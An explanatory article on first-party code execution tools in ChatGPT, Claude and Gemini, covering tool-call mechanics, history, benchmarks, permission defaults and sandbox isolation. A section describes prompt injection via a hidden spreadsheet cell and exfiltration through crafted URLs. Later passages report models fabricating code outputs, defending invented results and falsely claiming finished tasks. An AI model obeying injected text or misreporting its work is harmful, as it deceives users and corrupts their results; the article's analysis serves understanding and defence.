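# First-party code execution tools in general-purpose language models and their trust properties

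## What a first-party code execution tool is

A first-party code execution tool lets a language model write programs that the model's provider runs. The provider is the company that operates the model and the product people use it in. OpenAI offers such a tool for the models in ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, and Google for Gemini. For example, if a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, the model writes a few lines of Python, the provider's servers run them in an isolated environment (a sandbox), and the reply includes the chart.

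The tool exists because a language model can only produce text, so other software has to execute any program it writes. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's March 2023 announcement of its first tools for ChatGPT, states that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text", and that another process must follow any instructions in that text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers, likewise states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

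This division matters for trust because the model can write a mistaken or harmful program, and the software that runs the program can be badly built. A provider can handle one of these problems well and the other poorly.

### One tool call, step by step

Anthropic's *Code execution tool* includes a small worked request, for the mean and standard deviation of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The cycle runs as follows:

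1. A developer's application sends a request to Anthropic. The request holds the user's question and a list of the tools that the model may call. Here the list has one entry, which gives the tool's version and its name.
2. Claude reads the question together with a description of the tool. Before answering, it writes a tool call: a block of structured text with the name of an operation and its input. The input might be a command that starts a short Python script.
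3. Anthropic's server takes the command out of the block and runs it in a container, an isolated workspace with its own files and processes.
4. The server writes a result block with whatever the program printed, any error messages, and a return code, which is zero if the run succeeded. This block joins the model's context, the text from which the model generates what comes next.
5. Claude continues from there, either with another call or with its answer.

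The developer's application takes no part in running the command. It receives a response containing the commands, their results and Claude's prose in order.

The mean is 5.5. The standard deviation is about 2.87 if the ten numbers are the whole population and about 3.03 if they are a sample from a larger one. The computer returns whichever figure Claude's formula specifies, so running the code prevents arithmetic errors but leaves the choice of method to the model. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* asks users to review the generated code and its assumptions before relying on a result.

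Google's *Code execution* reproduces a full exchange for a similar task, summing the first 50 prime numbers. Gemini writes a plan in prose and then a Python program that tests numbers one at a time. The program prints the 50 primes and their sum, 5,117. Gemini then states the total in a closing sentence. The program and its output stay in the transcript, where a reader can check them.

A model often needs more than one call. If its code fails, it can keep rewriting and rerunning the code until it works, according to *Code Interpreter*, OpenAI's developer guide to its current tool. Files also persist between calls in the same container, so a model can clean a data set in one call and plot it in another. A single request may therefore trigger several executions before the developer sees any reply. Anthropic caps the number of rounds. If Claude reaches the cap before finishing, the server returns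 the turn marked as paused, and the developer can send it back for Claude to continue.

### Who operates the tool and where the code runs

A code execution tool is first-party if the model's provider operates it and the code that the model writes runs on computers the provider controls. "First party" refers to the company whose model the person is already using, and any other company involved is a third party. The label identifies who operates the tool, but it is not by itself evidence that the tool is well built.

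| Arrangement | Who operates it | Where the code runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code displayed in a reply | No one | Nowhere, unless the reader runs it |
| Function calling | The application's developer | Wherever the developer chooses |
| Third-party plugin | Another company | Usually that company's servers |
| First-party code execution tool | The provider | The provider's servers |

Displayed code is the easiest of these to mistake for executed code, because the two can look identical on screen. Gemini will write C++ if asked, but Google's tool can run only Python. A model can also print a made-up "output" under a program that never ran. For this reason, the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, recommends opening the activity log beside a ChatGPT reply. He notes that ChatGPT might claim in its reply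 to have run a command, but it cannot fake the entries in the log.

Function calling follows the same cycle, except that the code runs on the developer's system. A developer writes a function, say one that looks up an order in a shop's database, and gives the model a description of it. The model outputs a call to the function with the order number, and the developer's software runs the function and sends back the result. According to Google Cloud's *Code execution*, code execution happens inside Google's systems and resolves in a single request, while function calling takes a further request to return each function's output. In function calling, a person has usually written the code in advance and the model fills in the inputs, whereas a code execution tool runs a program that the model has just written and that nobody may have read.

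A provider's name on a tool does not determine which kind it is. Anthropic publishes the specification for a tool that lets Claude issue commands in Bash, a standard command language, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful examples of tools like it. But the developer's application executes those commands, on a machine the developer chooses, so the tool fails the second test. Anthropic warns that when developers enable both this tool and the hosted one, Claude sometimes picks the wrong tool or acts as if a file saved in one environment existed in the other. It advises developers to explain the distinction in their instructions.

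A single product can also combine cloud execution with access to the user's computer. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's mode for longer tasks, runs in the cloud on the web and on phones, but its desktop version can also use local files and applications with the user's permission, according to an OpenAI explanation that Willison (2026) quoted in July.

A third-party plugin, in the broad sense, is any extension that another company runs. The original ChatGPT plugins are the simplest case. An outside company published a manifest, a short file that described its service for the model and pointed to the service's web interface. ChatGPT put the documentation for each plugin the user enabled into the model's context. When the model called a plugin, ChatGPT sent the request to the company's service, which returned its answer as text. The model had access to the description and the answer, but not to the code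 that produced the answer.

The broad sense also takes in later arrangements:

- GPT Actions, which connect a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user or company has configured) to an outside service.
- Apps and connectors, which link a model to accounts on services such as Slack or Google Drive.
- Servers for the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard by which models reach external tools and data.

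### From plugin to standard feature

OpenAI announced both kinds of tool for ChatGPT on March 23, 2023, and at the time called them all "plugins". Twelve outside organizations, including Expedia, Slack, Wolfram and Zapier, had made plugins, and OpenAI hosted two of its own, a web browser and a code interpreter. The interpreter ran Python in a session that lasted as long as the conversation. It had no internet access because OpenAI meant the third-party plugins to provide access to the outside world.

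OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that third-party plugins and browsing began rolling out to all paying Plus subscribers on May 12, 2023, and that the code interpreter followed on July 6. OpenAI switched off its own browsing tool on July 3, after learning that it could reproduce the full text of a web page when a user asked for it, and brought it back to Plus subscribers in September.

The outside plugins lasted about a year. Starting March 19, 2024, users could not install new plugins or start new conversations with existing ones, and existing plugin conversations ended on April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Zapier gave users of its plugin the same dates. According to DragApp's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, the official replacement was custom GPTs, which OpenAI had introduced in November 2023, and OpenAI adopted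 MCP in 2025.

OpenAI kept the interpreter but renamed it. It was calling the tool Advanced Data Analysis by August 28, 2023, and "data analysis" by May 2024. In December 2024 the settings screen for custom GPTs still listed a "Code Interpreter" option, and developers who use OpenAI's models through its API still turn on a tool called Code Interpreter. OpenAI adds that "the model knows it as the 'python tool'" and suggests that developers use that name in their prompts. *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, Breuss's reference entry for Python programmers, treats the ChatGPT feature and the developers' tool as one tool in two settings.

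The tools' abilities have changed as well as their names. In January 2026 Willison found that ChatGPT, once limited to Python, could run Bash commands directly, as well as JavaScript and nine other languages. Willison could find no official documentation of the upgrade and called it "ChatGPT Containers". Neither the feature's name nor its release notes reliably show what the tool can do in a given month.

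Meanwhile, the word "plugin" has returned with a different meaning. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* (autumn 2026) describes a plugin as a bundle that can contain connected apps, skills (reusable instructions for a kind of task) or both. A plugin that contains only skills need not contact any outside service, so a 2023 warning about "ChatGPT plugins" will be wrong about some of the entries in the current directory.

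Other providers built their own versions later. The Gemini tool became generally available to developers in March 2025, as Stephen and Martins (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.0 Deep Dive*. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a Python-only trial version dated May 22, 2025. Versions from August 2025 onward also accept Bash commands and let Claude create and edit files directly. Willison dates the equivalent feature in the Claude product to September 2025.

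Two smaller providers, Mistral AI and xAI, document tools of the same type. Mistral AI's assistant, Vibe, has one for Python and TypeScript. Mistral AI's *Code Interpreter* now describes the original tool as a legacy feature of the Chat tab, which the company is gradually removing, and directs paying users to a built-in replacement in the Work tab. xAI documents a code execution tool for its Grok models and classifies calls to it as server-side.

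These products are only loosely equivalent. All of them pass the two tests, but a tool that runs only Python lets a model do less than one that accepts any shell command.

### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Much of the security research on these tools concerns two kinds of attack. The first is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, so that the model acts for that person instead of its user. Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of suppliers' invoices and asks for the total owed. One supplier has typed a sentence into a cell, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system to count that supplier's invoices twice. The model receives both the cell and the user's request as text, and it may mistake the cell's contents for an instruction to follow. If it follows that instruction, it writes a program that runs without errors but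 computes the wrong total.

Exfiltration means moving data out to someone who is not entitled to it. A web address is enough to do this, because everything after the question mark is free text and the server that receives the request can record the whole address. If an attacker gets a model to open an address on the attacker's site with a user's private details added at the end, the request itself leaks those details, whatever page comes back.

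Willison raised this possibility for a ChatGPT tool that downloads files from the web into the container, and tested it. The tool rejected the constructed address because that address had not appeared earlier in the conversation. Willison thought the design was probably safe but wondered whether an experienced security researcher could get around it. That caution seems right, since the evidence is limited to one person's afternoon of testing.

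The two attacks often occur together, with an injected instruction causing the leak, but each can happen without the other. The doctored invoice leaks no data, and a company that runs a plugin can misuse what it receives from a user's conversation without hiding any instructions. Before the 2023 launch, OpenAI's testers found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and misuse the information they received. Cutting a sandbox off from the internet closes the most direct way out for data, but it doesn't block the injected sentence in the spreadsheet, which came in with a file that the user chose to upload.

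## What running code lets a model do

A language model without a code tool does arithmetic the same way it writes prose, by producing one likely piece of text after another. This works for 7 × 8 but is much less reliable for a calculation with forty steps. With a code tool, the model writes the procedure as code, and a computer runs it. The model still has to choose the right procedure and describe the result correctly, and most of the remaining errors occur in those two steps.

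### Calculation, files and images

Claude decides whether a request needs code. According to Anthropic, it normally runs code for calculations with large numbers or many steps, data analysis, charts, file handling, algorithms and simulations. It answers simple arithmetic questions without code. The container includes Python libraries for each kind of work, such as pandas for tables, matplotlib for charts and SymPy for algebra.

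Simulation is useful when a formula is hard to find. To estimate the chance that two people in a room of 23 share a birthday, a model can write a program that fills 100,000 imaginary rooms at random and counts how many contain a match. Although the program counts exactly, its result is an estimate that will usually fall within 0.3 percentage points of the true figure, about 50.7 percent.

For data work, the model reads a file, computes something from it and writes a new file. Claude can read and create spreadsheets, PDFs, Word documents and slides. In a Google demonstration that Stephen and Martins describe, a user asked Gemini aloud for a list of Tom Cruise films ranked by length. Gemini wrote Python to draw a bar chart and changed the colors on request. The code plots the running times the model supplies without verifying them, so any errors appear in the chart.

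Code also helps a model read images. OpenAI lists cropping, zooming, rotating and reading individual pixels among the uses of its tool. For example, if a chart's vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 over 400 pixels and the model's program measures a bar at 290 pixels, the bar's value is 72.5. This measurement is a better basis for an answer than a general impression of the image.

The model can also repair its own programs, because an error message often shows the faulty line or the missing variable. In an example from Stephen and Martins, Gemini looked for the shortest round trip through five Spanish cities. Its first program failed because of a library error. Gemini corrected the program, calculated the distances and drew the route. Such repair requires the program to fail visibly. A program that adds up the wrong column finishes normally, so the model gets no error message.

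### The standard deviation of ten numbers

The 2025 edition of Anthropic's guide includes the full program that Claude wrote to calculate the mean and standard deviation of the numbers from 1 to 10. The program uses functions from NumPy, a standard numerical library, and prints 5.5 and 2.8722813232690143. Claude then reports a standard deviation of "approximately 2.87".

The population standard deviation (2.87) and the sample standard deviation (3.03) differ only in the divisor. Both formulas subtract the mean from each number, square the differences and add them, which gives 82.5. The population formula then divides by 10 and the sample formula by 9, and each takes the square root of the result (√8.25 and √9.17).

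By default, NumPy uses the population formula and pandas, which is in the same container, uses the sample formula. So Claude could have reported 3.03 from the same ten numbers by using pandas instead. The request didn't specify a formula, and Claude didn't say in its closing sentence which one it used.

The population and sample formulas give answers that differ by about 5 percent, though the printed result has seventeen digits. The population formula is reasonable for the bare list in the example, but a researcher would normally want the sample formula for blood-pressure readings from ten patients in a trial. A reader who knows the difference can tell which formula was used from one line of the program, but not from "2.87" alone.

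### Code that calls other tools

In the uses described so far, the program works on data already in the container. A newer arrangement lets the program request data while it runs. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how code in the sandbox can call tools that a developer has connected to Claude, such as one that queries a company database.

Anthropic's example is a check on whether 20 employees have stayed within their expense budgets. With ordinary function calling, Claude requests one employee's records, reads them, requests the next employee's, and so on through 20 rounds. Thousands of expense items end up in its context. With programmatic calling, the work goes as follows:

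1. The developer marks the expense-lookup tool as one that code may call.
2. Claude writes a single script that loops over the employees, calls the tool for each, and compares the total with the budget.
3. When the script reaches a call, it pauses. Anthropic's server passes the request to the developer's application, which looks up the records and returns them.
4. The records go to the waiting script, not to Claude, and the script continues.
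5. At the end, Claude receives only what the script prints, here a short list of employees who overspent.

A script can reduce hundreds of kilobytes of records to a few lines, but the savings depend heavily on the task. On an internal benchmark for a project-management agent with 75 tools, Anthropic measured about 38 percent fewer billed input tokens (the chunks of text by which providers charge) and no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the model makes one or two calls per turn, scores were also unchanged, but costs rose by about 8 percent. A script can't save much when the model has to evaluate each result before choosing the next call.

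Web search is a natural application, because most of a typical web page is irrelevant to the question. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) introduced a version of search in which Claude writes code to filter the results before they enter its context. Anthropic's guide to the search tool explains that the search itself runs from inside code execution, as in the expense example, but with web pages in place of employee records.

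Both techniques keep material away from the model, so the model can miss something relevant. If the expense records contain the same hotel bill twice, a model reading them might detect the duplicate, but a script that only compares totals will report overspending without the reason. A search filter that keeps only paragraphs containing a certain word will drop a relevant paragraph that uses different words.

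### Measured gains

The idea that a model can reason by writing programs is older than the current products. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two 2023 papers, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Gao and colleagues. Early work reported gains of up to 13.5 percent on grade-school mathematics, but this is mostly of historical interest now because leading models come close to full marks on those problems.

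Newer tests compare the same model with and without code on harder material. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka made the broadest comparison of providers' own tools in *From Proof to Program* (2025). They gave seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 1,000 competition problems from a collection they call PyMath, once with the provider's code interpreter and once without. They chose problems for which Python helps but is not enough, so the results probably understate the benefit for plain computation.

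*Section 6*, an online summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's system card (its published test report) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports image results on LAB-Bench FigQA, a test of questions about figures from biology papers. Anthropic tested its web search filtering on BrowseComp, which requires finding one deliberately obscure fact, and on DeepsearchQA, which requires complete lists of answers.

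| Test | Model | Without code (%) | With code (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyMath | GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 |
| PyMath | GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 |
| PyMath | o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 |
| PyMath | GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| PyMath | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| PyMath | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| PyMath | Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 |
| FigQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.5 | 75.1 |
| FigQA | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.7 | 89.0 |
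| BrowseComp | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| BrowseComp | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3 | 61.6 |
| DeepsearchQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6 | 59.4 |
| DeepsearchQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.8 | 77.3 |

The DeepsearchQA figures are F1 scores, which fall if a list contains wrong answers or omits right ones. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

On PyMath the average gain is 5.5 points, but o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 account for more than four fifths of it. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly worse with the tool, and the two Gemini models' scores barely changed. With 1,000 problems, differences of about a point could easily be due to chance. All seven models are well behind current ones, so the table is better evidence that gains vary between models than of how much a current model would gain.

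The figure-reading gains are larger. With tools, Opus 4.6 came close to the human experts' score of 77.0 percent, and Mythos Preview, which beat the experts without tools, scored even higher. The models in that test had a separate image-cropping tool as well as Python, so running code may not account for all of the gains.

The search comparison is cleaner because Anthropic switched only the filtering on and off. The four gains average 11 percentage points, and the models used 24 percent fewer input tokens. When Anthropic weighted tokens by price, filtering lowered the total cost of running Sonnet 4.6 on both tests but raised it for Opus 4.6, since a model also has to write the filtering code. Anthropic was testing its own feature, but the gains are large enough that they seem unlikely to disappear in other tests.

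*E-Bench* (2026) tests models from outside the three big providers, such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen-3.7-Max, on product tasks that require many tool calls, with and without a code tool. On tasks where a model always used code when it was available, having the tool sharply reduced the number of separate calls, and scores often rose. On tasks where a model never used code, results hardly changed for the models with enough tasks of each type. A gain on those tasks would have suggested that something other than code was responsible.

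Some models may gain much more from running code than others partly because of how they work with the results. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that stronger models more often checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backward from the goal. Weak and strong models alike split problems into smaller parts. When the researchers trained three small models on examples of these habits, two improved. The third, Qwen3-8B, did worse than it did with standard training, so teaching these habits does not reliably help.

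### Did the code run, and did it answer the question?

When a model returns a number from a code tool, a user is likely to assume that the code ran, that the reply reports its output faithfully, and that the program computed what the user wanted to know. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the others are true.

Models have claimed to run code that they never ran. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research company, tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it often made things up when generating code and defended its invented outputs when users questioned them, according to the news site Futurism. It also claimed to have done computations on an external MacBook Pro and copied the results into ChatGPT. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that training for stronger reasoning increases tool hallucination in tests where the model has either no tool or only an irrelevant one, which suggests that the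 problem may not fade as models get better at reasoning.

Asking the model whether it ran the code is a poor check, and the execution record is a better one. The record still needs careful reading, because a return code of zero doesn't always mean success. In one example from Anthropic's guide to programmatic calling, a database request timed out and the program printed nothing, but the return code was still zero and only the error text revealed the problem.

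Even if the code did run, the reply may not match its output. In another example from the same guide, a user asks for a company's top five customers by revenue. The program prints the five customers and their revenues, and Claude's reply says that together they generated $167,500. That total is correct, but Claude added it up while writing the reply, without the tool's protection against arithmetic errors. A user can catch this by checking whether each number in the reply appears in the printed output.

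Claude can also tell a user that a report is finished when the user never receives the file. Anthropic's server returns only the files that a command leaves at the top level of a designated output folder, and Claude doesn't receive a list of the returned files. Anthropic advises developers to have Claude list the folder's contents in the same command that saves the file.

Newer models seem to misreport their work less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 found the model less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. It also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert falsehoods it judged mostly harmless.

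The hardest failure to spot is when a program runs properly and the model reports its output accurately, but the program answers a different question. In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) found examples while testing seven OpenAI and Google models on tasks designed to use up processor time, memory or disk space. Depending on the model, 6 to 38 percent of responses contained code that didn't work or that simplified the task too much to meet the request. Some of that simplification may have been caution about risky tasks, so the rates don't apply to everyday work.

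A subtler version of this problem occurs in mathematics, when a model tests cases instead of proving a claim. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A model that runs a program to test only the numbers from 0 to 39 might wrongly conclude that the formula always gives primes.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this habit "tool-induced myopia". They found that, on problems the models answered correctly, all seven left out more of the reference solution's steps when they had the tool. They also had GPT-5 compare each model's solutions with and without code, and on average it preferred the ones without. But for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most from the tool, it preferred the solutions with code, so the evidence for a general decline in reasoning is weaker than the average suggests.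 Missing steps also matter little to a user who needs only the final number.

Visible code lets a user check which file the program opened, which rows it dropped and which formula it applied, and visible output lets the user see the numbers before the model describes them. However, the user doesn't always see everything the model runs. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, a commentary on the launch of o3, the blogger thezvi noted that ChatGPT ran some of its Python visibly and some invisibly. The explanation for the hidden runs came from the model itself, so it deserves some skepticism.

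Anthropic attaches a signed label to images, audio and video that Claude produces in its API sandbox. The label shows that the file came through Claude and when, but not whether a chart is right. To check a chart, a user can have the model run the same program on a few rows of data for which the user already knows the answer.

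## Who switches the tool on and who decides when it runs

Before a code execution tool runs anything, the provider has to make it available, an administrator or developer has to permit it, a user has to enable it, and the model has to choose it for the request. Default settings often meet the second and third conditions. Suppose an accountant whose company pays for Claude asks for a summary of a large spreadsheet. Anthropic offers the tool on the company's plan, and neither the company's administrator nor the accountant has turned it off. Claude's decision to use code for the summary may then be the only deliberate choice that any party made.

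### One line in an API request

A developer who uses a model through an API permits and enables the tool in one step, by adding it to the list of tools in the request.

| Provider | Entry in the list of tools |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | `{"type": "code_execution_20250825", "name": "code_execution"}` |
| OpenAI | `{"type": "code_interpreter", "container": {"type": "auto"}}` |
| Google Cloud | `{"codeExecution": {}}` |

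In Anthropic's entry, the type field selects the tool's version and the name field is always the same. OpenAI's entry must include a container object. If the developer sets it to "auto", OpenAI creates a container or reuses an active one from earlier in the exchange. The developer can instead create a container beforehand and put its ID in the entry. Either way, the developer can choose the container's memory, from 1 GB (the default) to 64 GB.

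The person typing the question plays no part in switching the tool on or deciding when it runs. A tutoring company could add the tool to every request, and its pupils would know only if the company told them in its app.

Adding the tool can have effects even if the model never runs code. Google Cloud warns that adding it sometimes worsens other output, such as stories. If a request includes files for the container, Anthropic loads them before Claude starts work, so it counts the container's time as billable even if Claude never calls the tool.

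### When the model runs code

By default, the model decides when to run code. Anthropic gives the most detailed account of how Claude decides. Claude runs code for the heavier calculations and file work described earlier, and when a user explicitly asks it to "run", "compute" or "execute" something. It answers directly when the request is factual, conversational or creative, or needs only a simple unit conversion or translation. For borderline cases, Anthropic suggests that users add a phrase such as "run code to verify this". The account describes what Claude tends to do, and no software enforces it.

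A developer can use instructions to change how readily the model runs code. In an OpenAI example, the developer tells the model that it is a math tutor and should write and run code for every math question. The user then asks it to solve 3x + 11 = 14. A current model hardly needs Python for this, but the instruction requires it.

Models don't always follow instructions, so APIs also have a `tool_choice` setting that can require a call. Another OpenAI example sets it to "required" in a request where Code Interpreter is the only tool, so the model must use it to multiply 4 by 3.82 and take the square root twice. The `max_tool_calls` setting caps the number of calls to built-in tools in one response, and OpenAI ignores any further attempts.

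Anthropic's *Define tools* gives four values for the equivalent setting: "auto" lets Claude choose, "any" requires some tool, "tool" requires a particular one, and "none" prevents tool use. According to a model note in Albert (2024), in *Tool choice*, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts a forced call, but Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 return an error. One workaround the note gives for those models is to leave the setting on "auto" and name the tool in the instructions. Developers can therefore prevent code execution on some of Anthropic's strongest models but can't force it.

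A forced call also guarantees less than a developer might expect. In one of Albert's tests, the request forced Claude to score the sentiment of a message from someone who had four cats and had just adopted two more. Claude produced the scores but also called a calculator in the same turn to add 4 and 2. With a code tool, a program that only prints the model's guess would meet the requirement as well as one that calculates the number.

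### Defaults in Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Claude has a switch labeled "Code execution and file creation", and Anthropic has changed its default setting. PPC Land's *Claude launches file creation for professional documents* lists the settings at launch, and Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists the current ones.

| Claude plan | At launch | Now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pro and Max | Off until the user turned it on | On |
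| Team | On for the organization, but each member had to turn it on | On |
| Enterprise | Off for the organization, and members had to opt in as well | On for new organizations |

Code execution in Claude is now on by default for free users too. At launch, users who ran code had usually chosen to allow it, but now they may never have opened the settings page. Internet access has a separate default, and Anthropic's page lists two different defaults for Team plans, so an owner should check the setting itself.

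On Enterprise plans, code execution has to be enabled at four levels: Anthropic's contract with the customer, the organization's setting, the custom roles that administrators assign to groups, and the member's personal setting. A member with several roles meets the role requirement if any one of them grants code execution. An administrator who wants to be certain that nobody runs code therefore has to turn it off for the whole organization. Roles set to "All capabilities" also gain new features as Anthropic launches them, so administrators who choose that setting approve those features in advance.

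Anthropic can also turn the tool off partway through a chat. After Claude uses a person's linked bank accounts through its Personal Finance feature, it may be unable to run code for the rest of that conversation.

It is harder to tell which of ChatGPT's controls apply to its code execution tool. OpenAI says ChatGPT writes and runs Python for some data-analysis tasks, but its help page on the subject describes no switch for the user. For companies, OpenAI's *Feature controls and integrations with your tools* (2025) describes a control over code execution in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for longer documents and programs, and says that owners of the smaller Business workspaces have fewer controls. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes separate permissions for Work tasks in the cloud and on a member's own computer. Neither guide lists a switch for ordinary data analysis,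 but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because OpenAI presents the Enterprise list as a set of examples.

Where ChatGPT does have a permission, its roles combine much as Claude's do. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, a role that turns a feature off doesn't block a member who has another role that turns it on. The exception is a Lockdown Mode role, which restricts features that use the network even when an ordinary role allows them.

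The tool is least visible in Google's consumer products. *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* explains how to upload a spreadsheet and ask for a chart, but doesn't mention code or a setting for it. 9to5Google reported at launch that Gemini in Google Sheets answers simple questions with formulas and writes Python for complex ones. The user asks in the same way in both cases and doesn't choose the method.

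### Activation that is easy to miss

Developers can also turn on code execution without listing it, by using Anthropic's filtered web search or web fetch, its tool for retrieving pages. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, filtering has been the default since the February 2026 version, and Anthropic supplies a container whenever filtering runs. The container has no extra charge, so no separate fee alerts the developer that code is running.

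*Anthropic server tools*, from the web application framework Symfony, warns developers that newer versions of Anthropic's search tool include code execution, and that Symfony doesn't convert the resulting code blocks into its own format. An application built on Symfony might therefore never show its users that code ran. Symfony uses the March 2025 version of the search tool unless a developer asks for a newer one.

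For most uses, it seems fair to treat turning on web search as consent to running code. The code is a means to the results the developer asked for, it runs on the computers of a company the developer already relies on, and Anthropic documents it. Developers don't separately approve the software that ranks search results, and a script that filters them is not obviously different.

This reasoning fails when the added step changes something the customer had arranged. Some organizations have a zero data retention agreement, which Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines as one under which Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after it has returned the response. Code execution falls outside that agreement because Anthropic keeps container data for up to 30 days. As a result, the newer search and fetch tools are not eligible by default, according to Anthropic's *Server tools*. Filtered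 search is also ineligible for Anthropic's arrangements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A developer at a clinic could switch from basic to filtered search by changing a date in the tool's name, and might think of this as a routine update, not as agreement to different rules for patients' data.

Developers can fix this by setting `"allowed_callers": ["direct"]`, which makes Claude call the search itself and skip the filtering code, but they have to know about the problem to look for the setting.

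When a request includes Code Interpreter, OpenAI automatically copies any files in the model's input into the container. If a developer sends an employment contract for a summary and a spreadsheet for a calculation, code can read both files, even though only the spreadsheet needs it. OpenAI already had the contract, so the copy doesn't expose it to another company. But if the spreadsheet contains an injected instruction, the resulting program can open the contract too. Anthropic has developers mark each file they want in the container, which takes more work but makes the choice explicit.

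*Implement Claude Cowork securely*, a guide from the security company PromptArmor, reports that an organization must enable cloud code execution before it can enable skills, and skills before it can use plugins. Plugins apply to Cowork, Claude's mode for longer tasks, but the code execution setting's label suggests that it affects only chat. An administrator still has to turn on code execution, but someone who wants one plugin may pay little attention to what the setting allows.

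### Why hosted code rarely needs approval

Once the tool is on, the model can usually run one program after another without asking. For an outside service such as Slack, a Claude administrator can require members to confirm each call, but code execution is either on or off. This is mainly because a program in a hosted sandbox works on copies. If it deletes a spreadsheet in the container, the original is still on the user's computer. Another reason is that many users couldn't judge a page of Python if the product showed it to them.

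The case for asking permission is stronger when code runs on the user's own machine, where Anthropic has tried both approaches. Claude Code, its coding agent, originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. In *Beyond permission prompts*, an Anthropic post from October 2025, Dworken and Weller-Davies argue that these prompts made people less safe. Someone who has to click "approve" all day stops reading the prompts, a problem they call approval fatigue. Each prompt about a harmless command then makes the user a little more likely to approve a dangerous one.

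Anthropic enforced limits on Claude Code in the operating system. Inside the new sandbox, Claude Code can run commands without asking, change files in its working folder, and contact approved servers. If a command would exceed these limits, the user gets a prompt. In Anthropic's internal use, permission prompts fell by 84 percent.

The figure measures interruptions, which can fall without any reduction in harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many bad commands its staff approved before the change, or whether they read the remaining prompts more carefully. The argument about attention is still persuasive, because a prompt can't protect users who don't read it. But the size of the drop comes from one company's use of a local coding agent, and it can't be applied directly to hosted tools, most of which had no prompts to remove.

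Permission prompts also tell users what is happening, so a user who sees 16 prompts instead of 100 has fewer chances to notice that the model has misunderstood the task. The sandbox doesn't make up for this, because it reacts only when a command crosses its boundary. If Claude Code overwrites the wrong file in the project folder, no prompt appears because the action is within its limits. An ordinary mistake in a hosted program doesn't trigger a prompt either.

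A record that the user can open afterward is a partial substitute. ChatGPT sometimes shows a View Analysis option that reveals the Python it used, according to the University of Maine System's *ChatGPT* guide, and Gemini in Sheets has a similar option called "Analysis steps". People who use a model through another company's app may see less. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, developers have to request the output of Python runs, and those who do might not show it to users.

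Anthropic provides summaries of what Claude is doing and recommends that users monitor it and stop it if it uses data unexpectedly. This advice is reasonable, but users will probably tire of watching summaries, as they did of reading permission prompts, and a short program can finish before anyone tries to stop it.

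## How the sandbox confines the code

Hosted programs usually run without anyone's approval, so the sandbox has to limit the damage a bad one can do. Suppose a sales manager uploads a customer list, and an instruction hidden in the file leads the model to write a hostile program. The program might try to take over the server, read another company's files, send the list to a stranger, or run forever. A different limit applies to each of these, and a provider can make some limits stricter than others.

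### Separation from the host computer

A program can't read a file or open a network connection on its own. It makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. For example, a Python program makes a system call when it opens the file `customers.csv`. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a program that exploits a bug in the kernel may gain control of the machine too. Sandboxes differ mainly in which software handles the system call.

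In an ordinary container, such as one made with Docker, the host's Linux kernel handles the program's system calls. Linux uses namespaces to hide other files and processes from the program, and a filter called seccomp can block system calls the program doesn't need. But all the containers on a server share one kernel of about 40 million lines of code. Shayon points out in *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* that a single bug in how the kernel reads network packets affects every container on the host.

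gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel in between. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* describes it as a "userspace kernel", which means that it runs as an ordinary program without the host kernel's powers. Its main component, the Sentry, answers the Python program's system calls. According to Northflank, a hosting company that uses gVisor, a separate process handles access to files, and seccomp filters restrict what the Sentry can request from the host. A hostile program would have to break the Sentry and then find a bug in the host kernel that it could reach through the few calls the filters allow. The extra layer slows down programs that make many system calls.

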